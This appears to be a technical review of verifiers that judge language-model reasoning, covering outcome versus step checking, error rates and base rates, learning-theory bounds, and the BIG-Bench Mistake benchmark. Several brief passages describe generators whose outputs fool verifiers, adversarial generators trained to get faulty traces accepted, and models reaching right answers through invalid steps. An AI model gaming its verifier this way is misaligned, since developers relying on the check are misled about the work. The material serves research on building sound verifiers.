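# Evaluating verifiers for language model reasoning on synthetic algorithmic tasks

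## What a verifier is and how a synthetic task tests it

A verifier is a model or program that judges whether a piece of reasoning, or the answer it leads to, is correct. The model that produces the reasoning is called the generator. Language models solve most multi-step problems by writing out intermediate steps before the answer, and the steps and answer together are called the reasoning trace. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of many sampled solutions, to filter out bad ones, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favor outputs with high scores. In each case, the verifier's mistakes affect the finished system.

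Much of what researchers know about those mistakes comes from synthetic algorithmic tasks, such as sorting a list of words, balancing brackets, filling in a Sudoku, colouring a graph or adding two numbers. A program can generate any number of these problems, and a known procedure determines what counts as correct. The tasks differ greatly from the mathematics, code and medical questions for which people want verifiers, so it matters how far the results carry over.

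### Where trained verifiers came from

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced the trained verifier in its present form in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They collected 8,500 school mathematics word problems (the dataset GSM8K), trained a generator on them, and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They labeled a solution "correct" if its final answer matched the reference, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict that label. At test time, the generator wrote 100 new solutions to each problem and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score, a method now known as Best-of-N. A model with 6 billion parameters plus a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion.

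Cobbe and colleagues also made two smaller observations that have held up. Performance rose with the number of sampled solutions up to about 400 and then began to fall, which they attributed to the search finding solutions that fool the verifier. A verifier much smaller than its generator still worked, which made them suspect that it relied on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

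Labels for individual steps followed a year later. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked human annotators to mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model-written solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. Training on steps and training on final answers led to similar rates of wrong answers. But among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a wrong step fell from 14.0% in the best earlier work to 3.4%. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human step labels on harder competition problems. On these problems, the step-trained verifier chose a right answer more often than the answer-trained one, and did so for 78.2% of the test problems.

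### One sum, three traces

Column addition is about the smallest task on which the difference between checking answers and checking steps shows up. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained language models to write it out digit by digit, carries included, using sums such as 29 + 57. Take 478 + 256, whose answer is 734, and three traces that a generator might produce for it:

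| Step | Correct trace | Dropped carry | Cancelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ones | 8 + 6 = 14, write 4, carry 1 | 8 + 6 = 14, write 4, carry 1 | 8 + 6 = 14, write 4, carry 0 |
| 2. Tens | 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, write 3, carry 1 | 7 + 5 = 12, write 2, carry 1 | 7 + 5 + 0 = 13, write 3, carry 1 |
| 3. Hundreds | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, write 7 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, write 7 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, write 7 |
| Answer | 734 | 724 | 734 |

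Outcome verification evaluates only the final answer or the solution as a whole. A check on the final answer accepts both the correct trace and the trace with cancelling errors, because both end in 734, and rejects the trace with the dropped carry. Process verification evaluates each step given the steps before it. It rejects the trace with the dropped carry at step 2 and the trace with cancelling errors at step 1, where the carry should have been 1.

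*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the step check. A verifier is a function h that takes a problem x₀ and a partial trace (x₁, …, xₜ) and returns YES if xₜ follows legitimately from what precedes it, and NO otherwise. To check a full trace, one runs h on the first step, then on the first two, and so on. The trace passes if every run returns YES; otherwise, the first NO marks the error. The definition places no requirement on h's output for steps after the first faulty one.

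That last clause addresses the question of whether a step that follows an error can be correct. In step 3 of the dropped-carry trace, the arithmetic and the carry it uses are both fine, but an earlier error has already made the solution wrong. *ProcessBench* (2024), a test built on mathematical solutions, avoids the question by asking only for the earliest wrong step, or for a statement that there is none. Lightman and colleagues likewise supervised their model only up to the first incorrect step.

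Models do sometimes reach right answers through faulty steps, as in the cancelling trace. *EngTrace* (2025) reports that an automatic arithmetic check flagged slips in 0.6% to 14.3% of the correct answers from five recent models on engineering problems. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) names the extreme cases, including "miracle steps", where invalid work suddenly arrives at the correct answer. It is less clear how much these errors matter. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) sorts 24 traces that combined a correct answer with an error in the reasoning. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it; in seven, it concerned a side claim; and in seven, it was a numerical or algebraic slip that did not affect the conclusion. The argument for the answer failed in only two. A reader could not have found the error from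 the answer alone in any of the 24.

The designer has to decide what "correct" means before anyone can count a verifier's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, point out that accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is an error if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not if the designer wants right answers. Cobbe and colleagues (2021) described a sample solution with a correct answer and a faulty explanation, to which their verifier gave a low score. The low score was a mistake according to the answer labels, but they remarked that the verifier was right.

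### The forms a verifier takes

For the sum, the obvious verifier is a program that adds 478 and 256 and compares the result with the model's answer. When a problem has many valid solutions, the program instead checks whether the answer satisfies the problem's rules. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* for Sudoku and for 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part conditions. Programs are exact on the cases their rules cover but unreliable on others. For example, *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes a rule that treats "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers.

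A second form of verifier is an existing language model with a suitable prompt and no extra training. Lu and colleagues tested only this kind. Each model received a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned in writing, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

Cobbe and colleagues' verifier was a trained classifier that takes a solution and returns a number between 0 and 1. A classifier that scores each step this way is a process reward model. To score a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores and treated the product as the probability that every step is correct.

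The fourth form is a model trained to write out its check before giving a verdict. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained models to end each written check with "Yes" or "No", and used the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 separately sampled checks, as the score. One of their examples shows why writing out the check might help. In the problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off if bought as a bundle. The proposed solution misses the word "each" and calculates the bundle price as $8. A classifier scored this solution 0.999. The written check recalculated the price as $20 × 0.8 = $16, and the score was 0.0015. Recalculating the price exposed the error here, but one hand-picked example can't show how often that happens.

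### The parts of a synthetic test

*RLVE* (2025), a collection of training environments for language models, provides most of the parts needed to test a verifier. Each environment has an input template, a program that generates problems, a program that checks solutions, and a whole-number difficulty level. In the sorting environment, a higher level means a longer array. The test also needs traces for the verifier to judge and a way to score its judgements.

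For addition, the instance generator draws two random numbers, and the size setting is the number of digits. Designs differ most in their traces, because the errors in them can come from a model or from a program.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) used a model's own errors. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, was given three-digit sums like 478 + 256, and 800 of them were collected, balanced between right and wrong results. The detectors were small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, and most predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the answer would be right. An answer counted as right if its first digit was right, since most of this model's errors fell there, so 724 would count as a correct answer to 478 + 256, which is 734. Errors like these are realistic for the model that made them, but they become scarce as the model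 improves, and nobody controls which kinds appear. The BIG-Bench Mistake dataset also takes its traces from a model.

Inserting errors by program gives that control. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) wrote eight templates for one-step word problems and replaced a correct number with a wrong one, either in the calculation or in the final answer. They paired each faulty solution with a sound one, and four small models, of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, judged between 59% and 99% of the pairs correctly. When the same wrong number appeared in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples," accuracy for Qwen-2.5-1.5B fell from about 60% to 12%. All four models had great difficulty with these errors, although they could all compute 5 + 8. The model components that drove the verdict compared digits between the two places and did no arithmetic. These models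 are small by current standards, so the figures may not hold for larger ones. But a verifier, whatever its size, can catch an error inserted in only one place by matching numbers, so a high score on such a test need not mean that it checks the arithmetic.

The ground-truth checker is the program or labelling rule that defines which answers or steps are correct. Checking the answer to a sum takes one line of code. To check steps, someone must also decide which ones are allowed. For example, a generator might solve 478 + 256 by writing 400 + 200 = 600, 70 + 50 = 120, 8 + 6 = 14, total 734. This reasoning is sound, but a checker written only for the column method will reject it or fail to parse it.

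Scoring compares the verifier's verdicts with the checker's. Step checks are usually scored strictly. Balcan and colleagues count a verifier as correct on a faulty trace only if its first NO falls on the first faulty step. A verifier that rejects the dropped-carry trace at step 3 therefore gets no credit, even though it was right to reject the trace.

The main reason to use synthetic tasks is that a program can label them. Uesato and colleagues had no reliable program for judging intermediate steps in word problems, so they used human annotators. They then discarded about 20% of the data, which came from annotators who disagreed too often with others or from problems that annotators flagged as ambiguous. For column addition, a short program can label every step of a million traces at almost no cost. Experimenters can also change the difficulty of a synthetic task while holding everything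 else fixed, which is hardly possible with exam questions. Finally, they can generate fresh instances, whereas a fixed public problem set may already be in a model's training data. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit ones. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides over 100 such generators.

### Two kinds of error, and why accuracy hides them

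A verifier makes a soundness error when it accepts something incorrect (a false positive) and a completeness error when it rejects something correct (a false negative). *Verify to Amplify* (2026) analyses a procedure in which generators propose the next step, a verifier checks it, and the system keeps sampling until a step passes or it reaches a limit. A completeness error can make this system give up and answer "I don't know". A soundness error can have the same result by leading the trace into a dead end, and it can also make the system return an incorrect trace as its answer.

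Two rates describe a verifier's accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect solutions it accepts. Both are needed, because a verifier can get a perfect TPR by accepting everything or a perfect FPR by rejecting everything. *VerifierBench* (2026) asks 19 models to write programs that check the work of AI agents. The programs rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid ones. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's programs rejected all of the attack cases but accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

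A user of the verifier usually wants to know something else: given that it accepted this solution, how likely is the solution to be correct? That is precision, and it depends on the base rate p, the share of correct solutions among those the generator produces. Correct solutions that pass make up p·TPR of the total, and incorrect ones that pass make up (1 − p)·FPR, so

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

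Take a verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, and let it judge 1,000 solutions from generators of different quality:

| Base rate p | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 450 | 100 | 82% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 270 | 140 | 66% | 83% |
| 0.05 | 45 | 190 | 19% | 80.5% |

When p falls from 0.3 to 0.05, accuracy barely changes, but precision drops from about two in three to one in five. At p = 0.05, even a verifier that rejects everything has an accuracy of 95%. Raising the TPR from 0.9 to 1 at this p increases precision only to 21%, while cutting the FPR from 0.2 to 0.02 increases it to 70%.

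This happens in practice. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that look for fabricated citations, where a "positive" is a bad entry the tool should flag. At a realistic base rate of 2%, only about 16% of the flags raised by the best independent verifier are correct. The ranking of the tools stayed essentially the same as the base rate varied between 1% and 5%, because it depends on the ratio of the two rates. A balanced test set, like the one Sun and colleagues used, can therefore show which of two verifiers is better but not whether either is good enough to use.

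Lu and colleagues point out that if a generator resamples until the verifier accepts a solution, the chance that the accepted solution is correct approaches the verifier's precision. The verifier gain is the improvement over the generator's unaided accuracy, here 36 points at p = 0.3 and 14 points at p = 0.05.

### Four directions of generalisation

The table holds the TPR and FPR fixed while p changes, but a real verifier's rates don't stay fixed. Gupta and Joshi cite one whose rate of correctly rejecting wrong solutions fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator grew stronger, so its FPR rose from 0.32 to 0.83. A verifier's error rates depend on the set of problems and the source of the traces. A distribution shift occurs when the cases a verifier is later used on differ from those it was trained or tested on. Four such shifts matter for verifiers of reasoning.

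The easiest generalization test to arrange uses instances longer than those in training. Nye and colleagues trained their addition models on numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on numbers of nine and ten. Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers on lists of two to four words and tested them on lists of five and six. A verifier can do worse on longer instances even if it judges single steps just as well. If each correct step scores 0.98 and a trace's score is the product of its step scores, a three-step trace scores 0.94 and a ten-step trace 0.82, so a threshold that suits short sums can reject correct long ones.

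Harder instances need not be longer. For example, 421 + 356 has no carries and 478 + 256 has two, so a verifier trained only on sums without carries has had no examples from which to learn carrying. Outside synthetic tasks, Zhang and colleagues trained on school word problems and tested on competition mathematics, which is harder but also covers new subject matter. With a generated task, one can raise the difficulty without changing the subject matter.

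A new task changes the procedure itself, or at least its setting. Sun and colleagues trained error detectors on bare sums and then applied them to word problems that need only addition, where accuracy stayed above 80%. This is encouraging, but the model had to write each step in the form a + b = c, so the operation was the same and only the setting was new. Going from addition to bracket matching would be a much harder test.

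The last shift is a new generator with different errors. A verifier trained on dropped carries may miss the errors of a generator that misaligns its columns, even on sums of the same size. Lu and colleagues found a related effect among prompted models, where a strong solver used as a verifier was more likely to accept wrong solutions from itself or its own model family. The shift can also happen with the same generator. Balcan and colleagues describe a setup in which the verifier marks step i as wrong, and the generator backs up, replaces the step and tries again until something passes. The new traces may be unlike any in the verifier's training data, and every retry is another chance for a soundness error.

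## Theory: what it takes to learn to check reasoning steps

Checking reasoning steps is easier when a verifier only judges traces like those in its training data than when its verdicts change what the generator writes next. Learning theory can quantify how much harder the second case is by working out how many labeled examples guarantee a low error rate, and on which traces the guarantee holds. Two papers by largely the same group apply this approach to step checking. The paper by Balcan and colleagues mostly studies problems or traces drawn from a fixed source, while *Verify to Amplify* allows traces to arrive in any order.

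### The assumption behind both papers

Both papers study the YES/NO step check, in which a trace fails at its first NO. The learner chooses from a set H of candidate verifiers, such as all the functions one neural network can compute with different weights. One member of H, written h\*, is always right, and training uses labeled traces to find h\* or a verifier close to it.

The central assumption is that a verifier can judge each step locally, from the problem and the steps before it. Column addition fits this well. To check the tens digit of 478 + 256, a verifier needs the two tens digits and the carry from the ones column.

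Local checks do not test whether the steps make progress toward a solution. A trace that writes 8 + 6 = 14 forty times contains no invalid step. In Sudoku, a solver can enter a digit that breaks no rule yet makes the grid impossible to complete, and a verifier that checks only the rules will accept it. *Verify to Amplify* acknowledges this limitation, which matters more for a mathematical proof than for a check that no action in a plan is unsafe. The expert who supplies the labels can address it by marking a step as correct only if it is both valid and useful, as a teacher grading homework might. In Sudoku, the expert would need a solver to determine whether the partial grid still has a solution.

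### Traces from a fixed source

In the simplest setting, training traces and later traces come from the same distribution, and each training trace is labeled with its first faulty step, or as having none. The goal is an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. If H is finite, Balcan and colleagues show that (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) traces are enough. A verifier with an error rate above ε makes no mistakes on m training traces with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so the probability that any such verifier in H does so is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m. With ε = δ = 1%, about 1,840 traces are enough for a million candidate verifiers, and about 690 more are enough for a billion.

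When H is infinite, the VC dimension replaces the number of candidates. It is the size of the largest set of cases that the members of H can label in every possible way. One of the paper's examples uses verifiers that accept a trace if a running total lies inside an interval. For two traces with different totals, intervals can produce all four possible labelings. For totals of 1, 2 and 3, no interval contains 1 and 3 but leaves out 2. The VC dimension is therefore 2, although there are infinitely many intervals.

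The number of traces needed to locate first errors reliably grows at most in proportion to (1/ε)(VC · log T + log(1/δ)), where T is the length of the longest trace. This bound is linear in the VC dimension but only logarithmic in trace length, so going from 10 steps to 100 doubles the log T factor.

The VC dimension of a language model is huge. In *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) analyze transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with a simplified attention mechanism. They find a VC dimension of roughly LW log(TW) for W weights, L layers and inputs of length T. With a billion weights and 24 layers, LW alone is 24 billion. Lightman and colleagues trained a useful verifier on only 800,000 step labels, so bounds of this kind don't explain why trained verifiers work. The bounds cover the worst case and ignore what a model has already learned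 in pretraining.

Step labels may not be necessary. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that reinforcement learning from whole-trace rewards is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the trace length. Under their bound, however, traces ten times as long may require 1,000 times as much data. The result also requires the training data to cover the steps that the trained model will later take, and a verifier's feedback can easily break that condition.

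### Never accepting a wrong trace

The guarantee for traces from a fixed source no longer holds once the generator starts rewriting rejected steps. Balcan and colleagues therefore also study a stronger goal, where the verifier must, on most problems, reject every faulty trace, even those from an adversary trained to fool it. The problems still come from a fixed distribution.

This requires little extra data if each problem has only a few correct traces, there are finitely many possible steps, and the learner is given all the correct traces for its training problems. The learner arranges these traces in a tree and treats every one-step departure from the tree as an error. The data requirement is again linear in the VC dimension, up to logarithmic factors. Column addition in a fixed format is an example, since each sum has exactly one correct trace. However, like any checker written for one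 method, the verifier rejects sound reasoning in other forms.

When there is a single correct trace and few possible steps, one can use such a verifier to generate the trace by trying each possible next step until the verifier returns YES, then moving on to the following step. Learning to check is then no easier than learning to solve. Checking can be easier than solving when the verifier only has to judge complete solutions. For example, a program can quickly confirm that an assignment satisfies a logical formula with exactly one solution, but under standard assumptions no efficient method finds that assignment.

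Learning can require much more data when problems have many correct traces and the learner sees only one of them, drawn at random, for each training problem. The learner can avoid accepting faulty traces by keeping every candidate verifier that fits the data and accepting a trace only if all of them accept it. This works because h\* is among them. But the amount of data needed can then grow linearly with the number of candidates, rather than logarithmically.

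Balcan and colleagues prove that no method avoids this in the worst case. They sort all possible traces for one problem into |H| groups, and each candidate verifier rejects a different group and accepts the rest. A correct training trace shows only that its own group is correct. With 1,000 candidates and 250 training traces, a verifier that accepts at least half of the correct traces will also accept faulty ones with probability at least one third. The requirement would be impossible to meet for a neural network. A billion 16-bit weights have 2^(16 billion) possible settings, a number with almost 5 billion digits, though its natural logarithm is only about 11 billion.

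Some tasks need much less data because of their structure. Suppose there are n kinds of step, and each of the 2^n candidates allows a different selection of them. The learner can accept only the kinds it has seen in correct traces, so the data it needs grows with n rather than 2^n. For 20 kinds, it scales with 20 instead of about a million. The same strategy works whenever the overlap of any two candidates is itself a candidate. Puzzles with a fixed list of legal moves, such as getting a farmer's goods across a river, have this form. Results on synthetic tasks therefore call for caution, since perfect soundness may take much less data to learn on them than on open-ended reasoning.

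### A worked example with vectors

Balcan and colleagues also describe a case where the learner makes few mistakes on any sequence of steps, even if the steps don't come from a distribution. Problems and steps consist of vectors with d coordinates, and all problems share the same hidden vectors. A step is valid if it lies in the span of the problem's vectors and the hidden ones, meaning that it can be built by scaling and adding them. After judging each step, the learner finds out whether it was valid.

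Assume first that all problem vectors are at right angles to the hidden ones. The learner keeps a list of directions, empty at the start, and returns YES only if the step lies in the span of the problem and the list. When it wrongly rejects a step, it subtracts the part of the step that lies in that span and adds the remainder to the list. Take d = 4 and the hidden vectors (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0):

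| Problem | Proposed step | Verdict | Truth | Added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 3, 0, 0) | NO | valid | (0, 3, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 7) | YES | valid | – |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 7) | NO | invalid | – |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | NO | valid | (0, 0, 1, 0) |

The step (0, 1, 0, 7) is valid for one problem and invalid for the other. After one mistake, the learner judges the step correctly for both problems. After its second mistake, it has learned the whole hidden span and makes no further mistakes.

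In general, a valid step is the sum of a problem part and a hidden part. Because these are at right angles, the subtraction removes the problem part and leaves a remainder in the hidden span. Everything on the list therefore lies in the hidden span, so the learner never accepts an invalid step. When it rejects a valid step, the remainder can't be zero, or the learner would have accepted the step. The remainder is also at right angles to everything on the list, so each mistake adds one dimension to the list's span. The hidden span has at most d dimensions, so the learner makes at most d mistakes.

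Without the right-angle assumption, the remainder can point away from the hidden vectors, and the list is no longer safe. For a single hidden vector, the paper gives another method that makes at most d + 1 mistakes, but some of these can be false acceptances.

### Learning from any sequence of traces

*Verify to Amplify* extends this kind of mistake counting to step verification in general. Problems and traces can come in any order, including an adversarial one. In each round, the learner predicts the first faulty step, or that there is none, and an expert then reveals the answer. Placing the first fault too late in the trace is a soundness mistake, because the learner has accepted a faulty step, while placing it too early is a completeness mistake.

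If both kinds of mistake count equally, the learner can use a majority vote. It accepts a step if most of the remaining candidates accept it, then drops the candidates that were wrong about it. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining candidates, so a learner that starts with 1,000 makes at most nine mistakes.

Forbidding soundness mistakes, in which a learner accepts a faulty step, can greatly increase the total number of mistakes. Suppose one of 1,000 steps is faulty, and each of 1,000 candidate verifiers rejects a different step. A learner that may never accept the faulty step has to reject every step it hasn't yet seen confirmed, so it can make 999 mistakes. A learner allowed one soundness mistake can accept every step until it makes that mistake, which shows it which step is faulty.

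The paper therefore limits the learner to k soundness mistakes, in which it wrongly answers YES. For learners that don't use randomness, the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension is exactly the lowest limit on total mistakes that the learner can then guarantee. The ordinary Littlestone dimension, named after Nick Littlestone, is defined by a game. In each round, an opponent picks a case, the learner answers, and the opponent declares the answer wrong. At least one candidate in H must always agree with everything declared so far. The dimension is the number of rounds the opponent can continue against the best play. The new version uses the same game but allows the learner at most k wrong YES answers.

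For any set of 1,000 candidates, the paper's general formula gives at most 999 mistakes with k = 0, 44 with k = 1, 18 with k = 2 and 12 with k = 3. Raising k from 0 to 1 therefore lowers the bound by about 96%.

A small budget doesn't always help, though. *Verify to Amplify* returns to the span example with one hidden vector, no right-angle assumption, and problems of at least d − 1 vectors. If the budget is d − 1, d − 1 mistakes in total are enough, but with any smaller budget, no finite number of mistakes is enough. Once the budget runs out, the learner has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate would, and each wrong rejection may eliminate only a thin slice of the infinitely many candidates.

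All of these results require an expert to label the traces produced by the learner's own verdicts. Recordings of the generator working with a perfect verifier would be easier to collect, but *Verify to Amplify* proves that they can be much worse training data. In the paper's construction, the generator behaves normally until the verifier rejects a correct step. After that, half of its proposals are one particular wrong step that it otherwise rarely proposes. A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so the recordings contain no examples of this behavior.

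Any verifier trained on m such recordings must either reject a correct step in at least about 5% of runs or accept a wrong one at a rate of at least order d/m, where d is now the VC dimension. Training on the learner's own interactions lowers the soundness error to about 1/m, with a completeness error of about d/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. This generator is contrived, so the theorem shows that the gap can occur, not that it is common. But the mechanism requires only a generator that behaves differently after an unjustified rejection.

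### What a step verifier can do for a weak generator

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a generator writes each step correctly 30% of the time when all the earlier steps are correct. The probability that it gets all ten right is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. If a perfect checker looked only at complete traces, the generator would need about 170,000 attempts on average to produce a correct trace.

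With a perfect step verifier and up to 20 tries per step, the chance of at least one correct proposal at a given step is 1 − 0.7^20, or 99.92%. The chance of getting all ten steps right is then 99.2%, and the process takes about 33 proposed steps on average.

Suppose 30% of the generator's steps are correct, the verifier accepts 90% of correct steps and 5% of wrong ones, and the generator retries until a step passes. An accepted step is then correct with probability 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05), or 88.5%. Ten accepted steps in a row are all correct about 30% of the time.

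| Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Tries per step | All ten steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | No verifier | 1 | 0.0006% |
| 100% | 0% | 20 | 99% |
| 90% | 5% | unlimited | 30% |
| 100% | 5% | unlimited | 33% |
| 90% | 0.5% | unlimited | 88% |

Eliminating the completeness errors barely helps, whereas cutting false acceptances by a factor of ten nearly triples the success rate. To reach 99%, the verifier could accept at most about one wrong step in 2,600. More tries can't make up for false acceptances, and in guided decoding a single one invalidates every later step that builds on it.

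The same limit appears when the generator writes whole programs and unit tests check them. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) finds that, once false positives are penalized, drawing more samples soon helps less and can even make results worse. The models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false positives are more likely on the harder ones that remain.

*Verify to Amplify* proves a version of this amplification for learned verifiers. It calls a generator α-good for a problem if, after any correct beginning, the generator writes a correct next step with probability at least α. If the generator is α-good for a fraction γ of problems, the trained system returns a wrong trace on at most a fraction ε_s of problems and answers "I don't know" on at most a fraction (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ. Here ε_s and ε_c bound the rates of soundness and completeness mistakes,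 and both shrink with more training problems. The result also holds for several generators, as long as each step has at least one generator that is good at it.

These rates are per problem, which makes them much stricter than the same rates per step. In the example above, a verifier that accepts 5% of wrong steps makes a soundness mistake on about 70% of problems.

### Where a language model may break the assumptions

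The theorem needs a minimum chance of success, α, at every step. If nine steps have a 30% chance and one has a 1% chance, 20 tries per step with a perfect verifier complete the problem only 18% of the time. The paper allows (1/α) ln(L/δ) tries per step, where L is the number of steps. With δ = 1%, that is 24 tries for α = 0.3 and 691 for α = 0.01. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) draws 10,000 solutions per problem on two mathematics datasets and finds many problems that the model solves only rarely. These are success rates for whole solutions, so the low rates could come from one very hard step or from many moderately hard ones.

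The sums above also treat repeated tries as independent. In column addition there is only one correct next line. If a verifier always gives the same verdict on the same text and wrongly rejects this line once, it will reject it on every try. If that happens at 10% of steps, only 0.9^10 = 35% of ten-step problems remain solvable, however many tries the generator gets. Repeated false acceptances have the opposite effect. If the 5% rate comes from a few places where the verifier accepts anything, and it accepts no wrong step elsewhere, the success rate rises from 30% to 69%, because retries no longer give every wrong step a new chance to pass. Two verifiers with the same average error rates can therefore differ greatly in how well they guide a generator. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) includes the correlation between repeated verifier calls in its model for this reason.

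Both papers mostly assume that H contains a perfect verifier, and nobody knows whether that is true of any language model. Balcan and colleagues also study the case where H has no perfect verifier and the data come from a fixed distribution. The learner can still get within ε of the best candidate in H, but the data requirement grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, a factor of 100 at ε = 1%. The best candidate may also accept wrong traces. *Verify to Amplify* leaves open the online version of this case and the problem of noisy expert labels. Its optimal algorithms may also be too slow in practice.

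The guarantees differ in which traces and problems they cover. The guarantee for learning from a fixed source of traces covers only new traces from that source, not traces from a new generator. The stronger goal of never accepting a wrong trace covers new generators, but only on problems from the same distribution. The online results cover longer problems, harder problems and new tasks, provided that H still contains a perfect verifier for them and an expert keeps correcting the learner. They limit the total number of mistakes but not their timing, so all of them could come just after a change of task.

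None of the theorems guarantees that a verifier trained on short problems will work on long ones without further labels. Whether it does depends on H. If the candidates in H are lists of legal moves, a verifier that has learned the moves will judge paths of any length correctly. A language model may be able to represent such a rule, but it can also represent others that agree with it on short traces and fail on long ones. Because short training traces can't be used to distinguish these rules, we need an experiment to find out which one a trained model has learned.

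## Tests of error finding in reasoning traces

Before training a verifier, one can ask an existing language model to find the first faulty step in a trace. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake to test this. The dataset contains 2,186 traces on five algorithmic tasks, each labelled with its first faulty step or as having none. GPT-4, the best model tested, matched 52.9% of the labels. Newer models reach about 90% on three of the tasks, but the best published score on word sorting, which looks like one of the easiest, is 64%.

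### The traces and their labels

PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large Google model, generated all the traces, one step at a time. Tyen and colleagues chose tasks where PaLM 2 did badly and where people without special training could recognise a mistake.

| Task | Problem | Traces | Wrong answer | Faulty step | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | Put words in alphabetical order | 300 | 255 | 266 | 11.7 |
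| Tracking shuffled objects | Follow who holds what through a series of swaps | 300 | 255 | 260 | 5.4 |
| Logical deduction | Work out the order of some objects from clues | 300 | 255 | 294 | 8.3 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Evaluate a nested expression | 300 | 255 | 238 | 5.0 |
| Dyck languages | Supply the brackets that close an unfinished string | 986 | 504 | 650 | 24.5 |

For the first four tasks, at least three people read each trace, marked each step as right or wrong, and stopped at the first wrong one. The majority decided the label. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), ranged from 0.979 for word sorting to 0.998 for tracking objects. The bracket traces vary so little in wording that a program could label most of them by writing out the expected steps and comparing the symbols.

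An alpha this high shows that the annotators applied the same standard, but not that the standard was right, since they all worked from the same guidelines and could see the correct answer to each problem. On the arithmetic task, there are 255 wrong answers but only 238 traces with a labeled faulty step, so at least 17 traces reach a wrong answer without any labeled mistake. In each of these, either the annotators missed an error or the exact-match comparison rejected a right answer written in an unexpected form.

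Human labeling is expensive, so Tyen and colleagues filled 85% of each hand-labeled set with traces that ended in a wrong answer. The sets therefore have many errors but few correct traces, especially since some traces with right answers also contain mistakes. In logical deduction, at least 39 of the 45 traces with right answers contain a mistake, and only six traces in the set have none. A verifier that rejected all six would lose only two points of accuracy. On word sorting, a verifier that never reports a mistake scores 11.3%. GPT-3.5-Turbo got the same score when it read whole traces, because it passed every correct trace and located no errors.

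### Three ways to ask for the error

Tyen and colleagues tested five models with three worked examples in the prompt, and gave credit for locating an error only if the model named the exact step. They used three prompting methods. In the first, the model read the whole trace and replied with a step number, or "No" if it found no error. In the second, it judged each step separately, answering only yes or no, and its first "no" marked the error. In the third, it wrote out a check of each step before judging it. GPT-4's average accuracy with these methods was 39.8%, 52.9% and 43.4%.

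The averages hide a trade-off between catching errors and leaving correct work alone. For GPT-4, in percent:

| Task | Correct traces passed: whole trace | Each step | Written checks | First errors located: whole trace | Each step | Written checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 88 | 82 | 59 | 28 | 39 | 31 |
| Tracking objects | 83 | 83 | 80 | 59 | 63 | 92 |
| Logical deduction | 100 | 100 | 0 | 39 | 67 | 11 |
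| Arithmetic | 53 | 47 | 27 | 42 | 42 | 45 |
| Dyck languages | 98 | 79 | 14 | 7 | 41 | 44 |

Judging each step separately located more errors than judging the whole trace at once on four tasks and as many on the fifth, but it passed fewer correct traces on three. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each call gives the model another chance to report a mistake, even when there is none. A simple calculation supports this explanation for the bracket task. If a model wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, it passes a correct 25-step trace 78% of the time, close to the 79% in the table.

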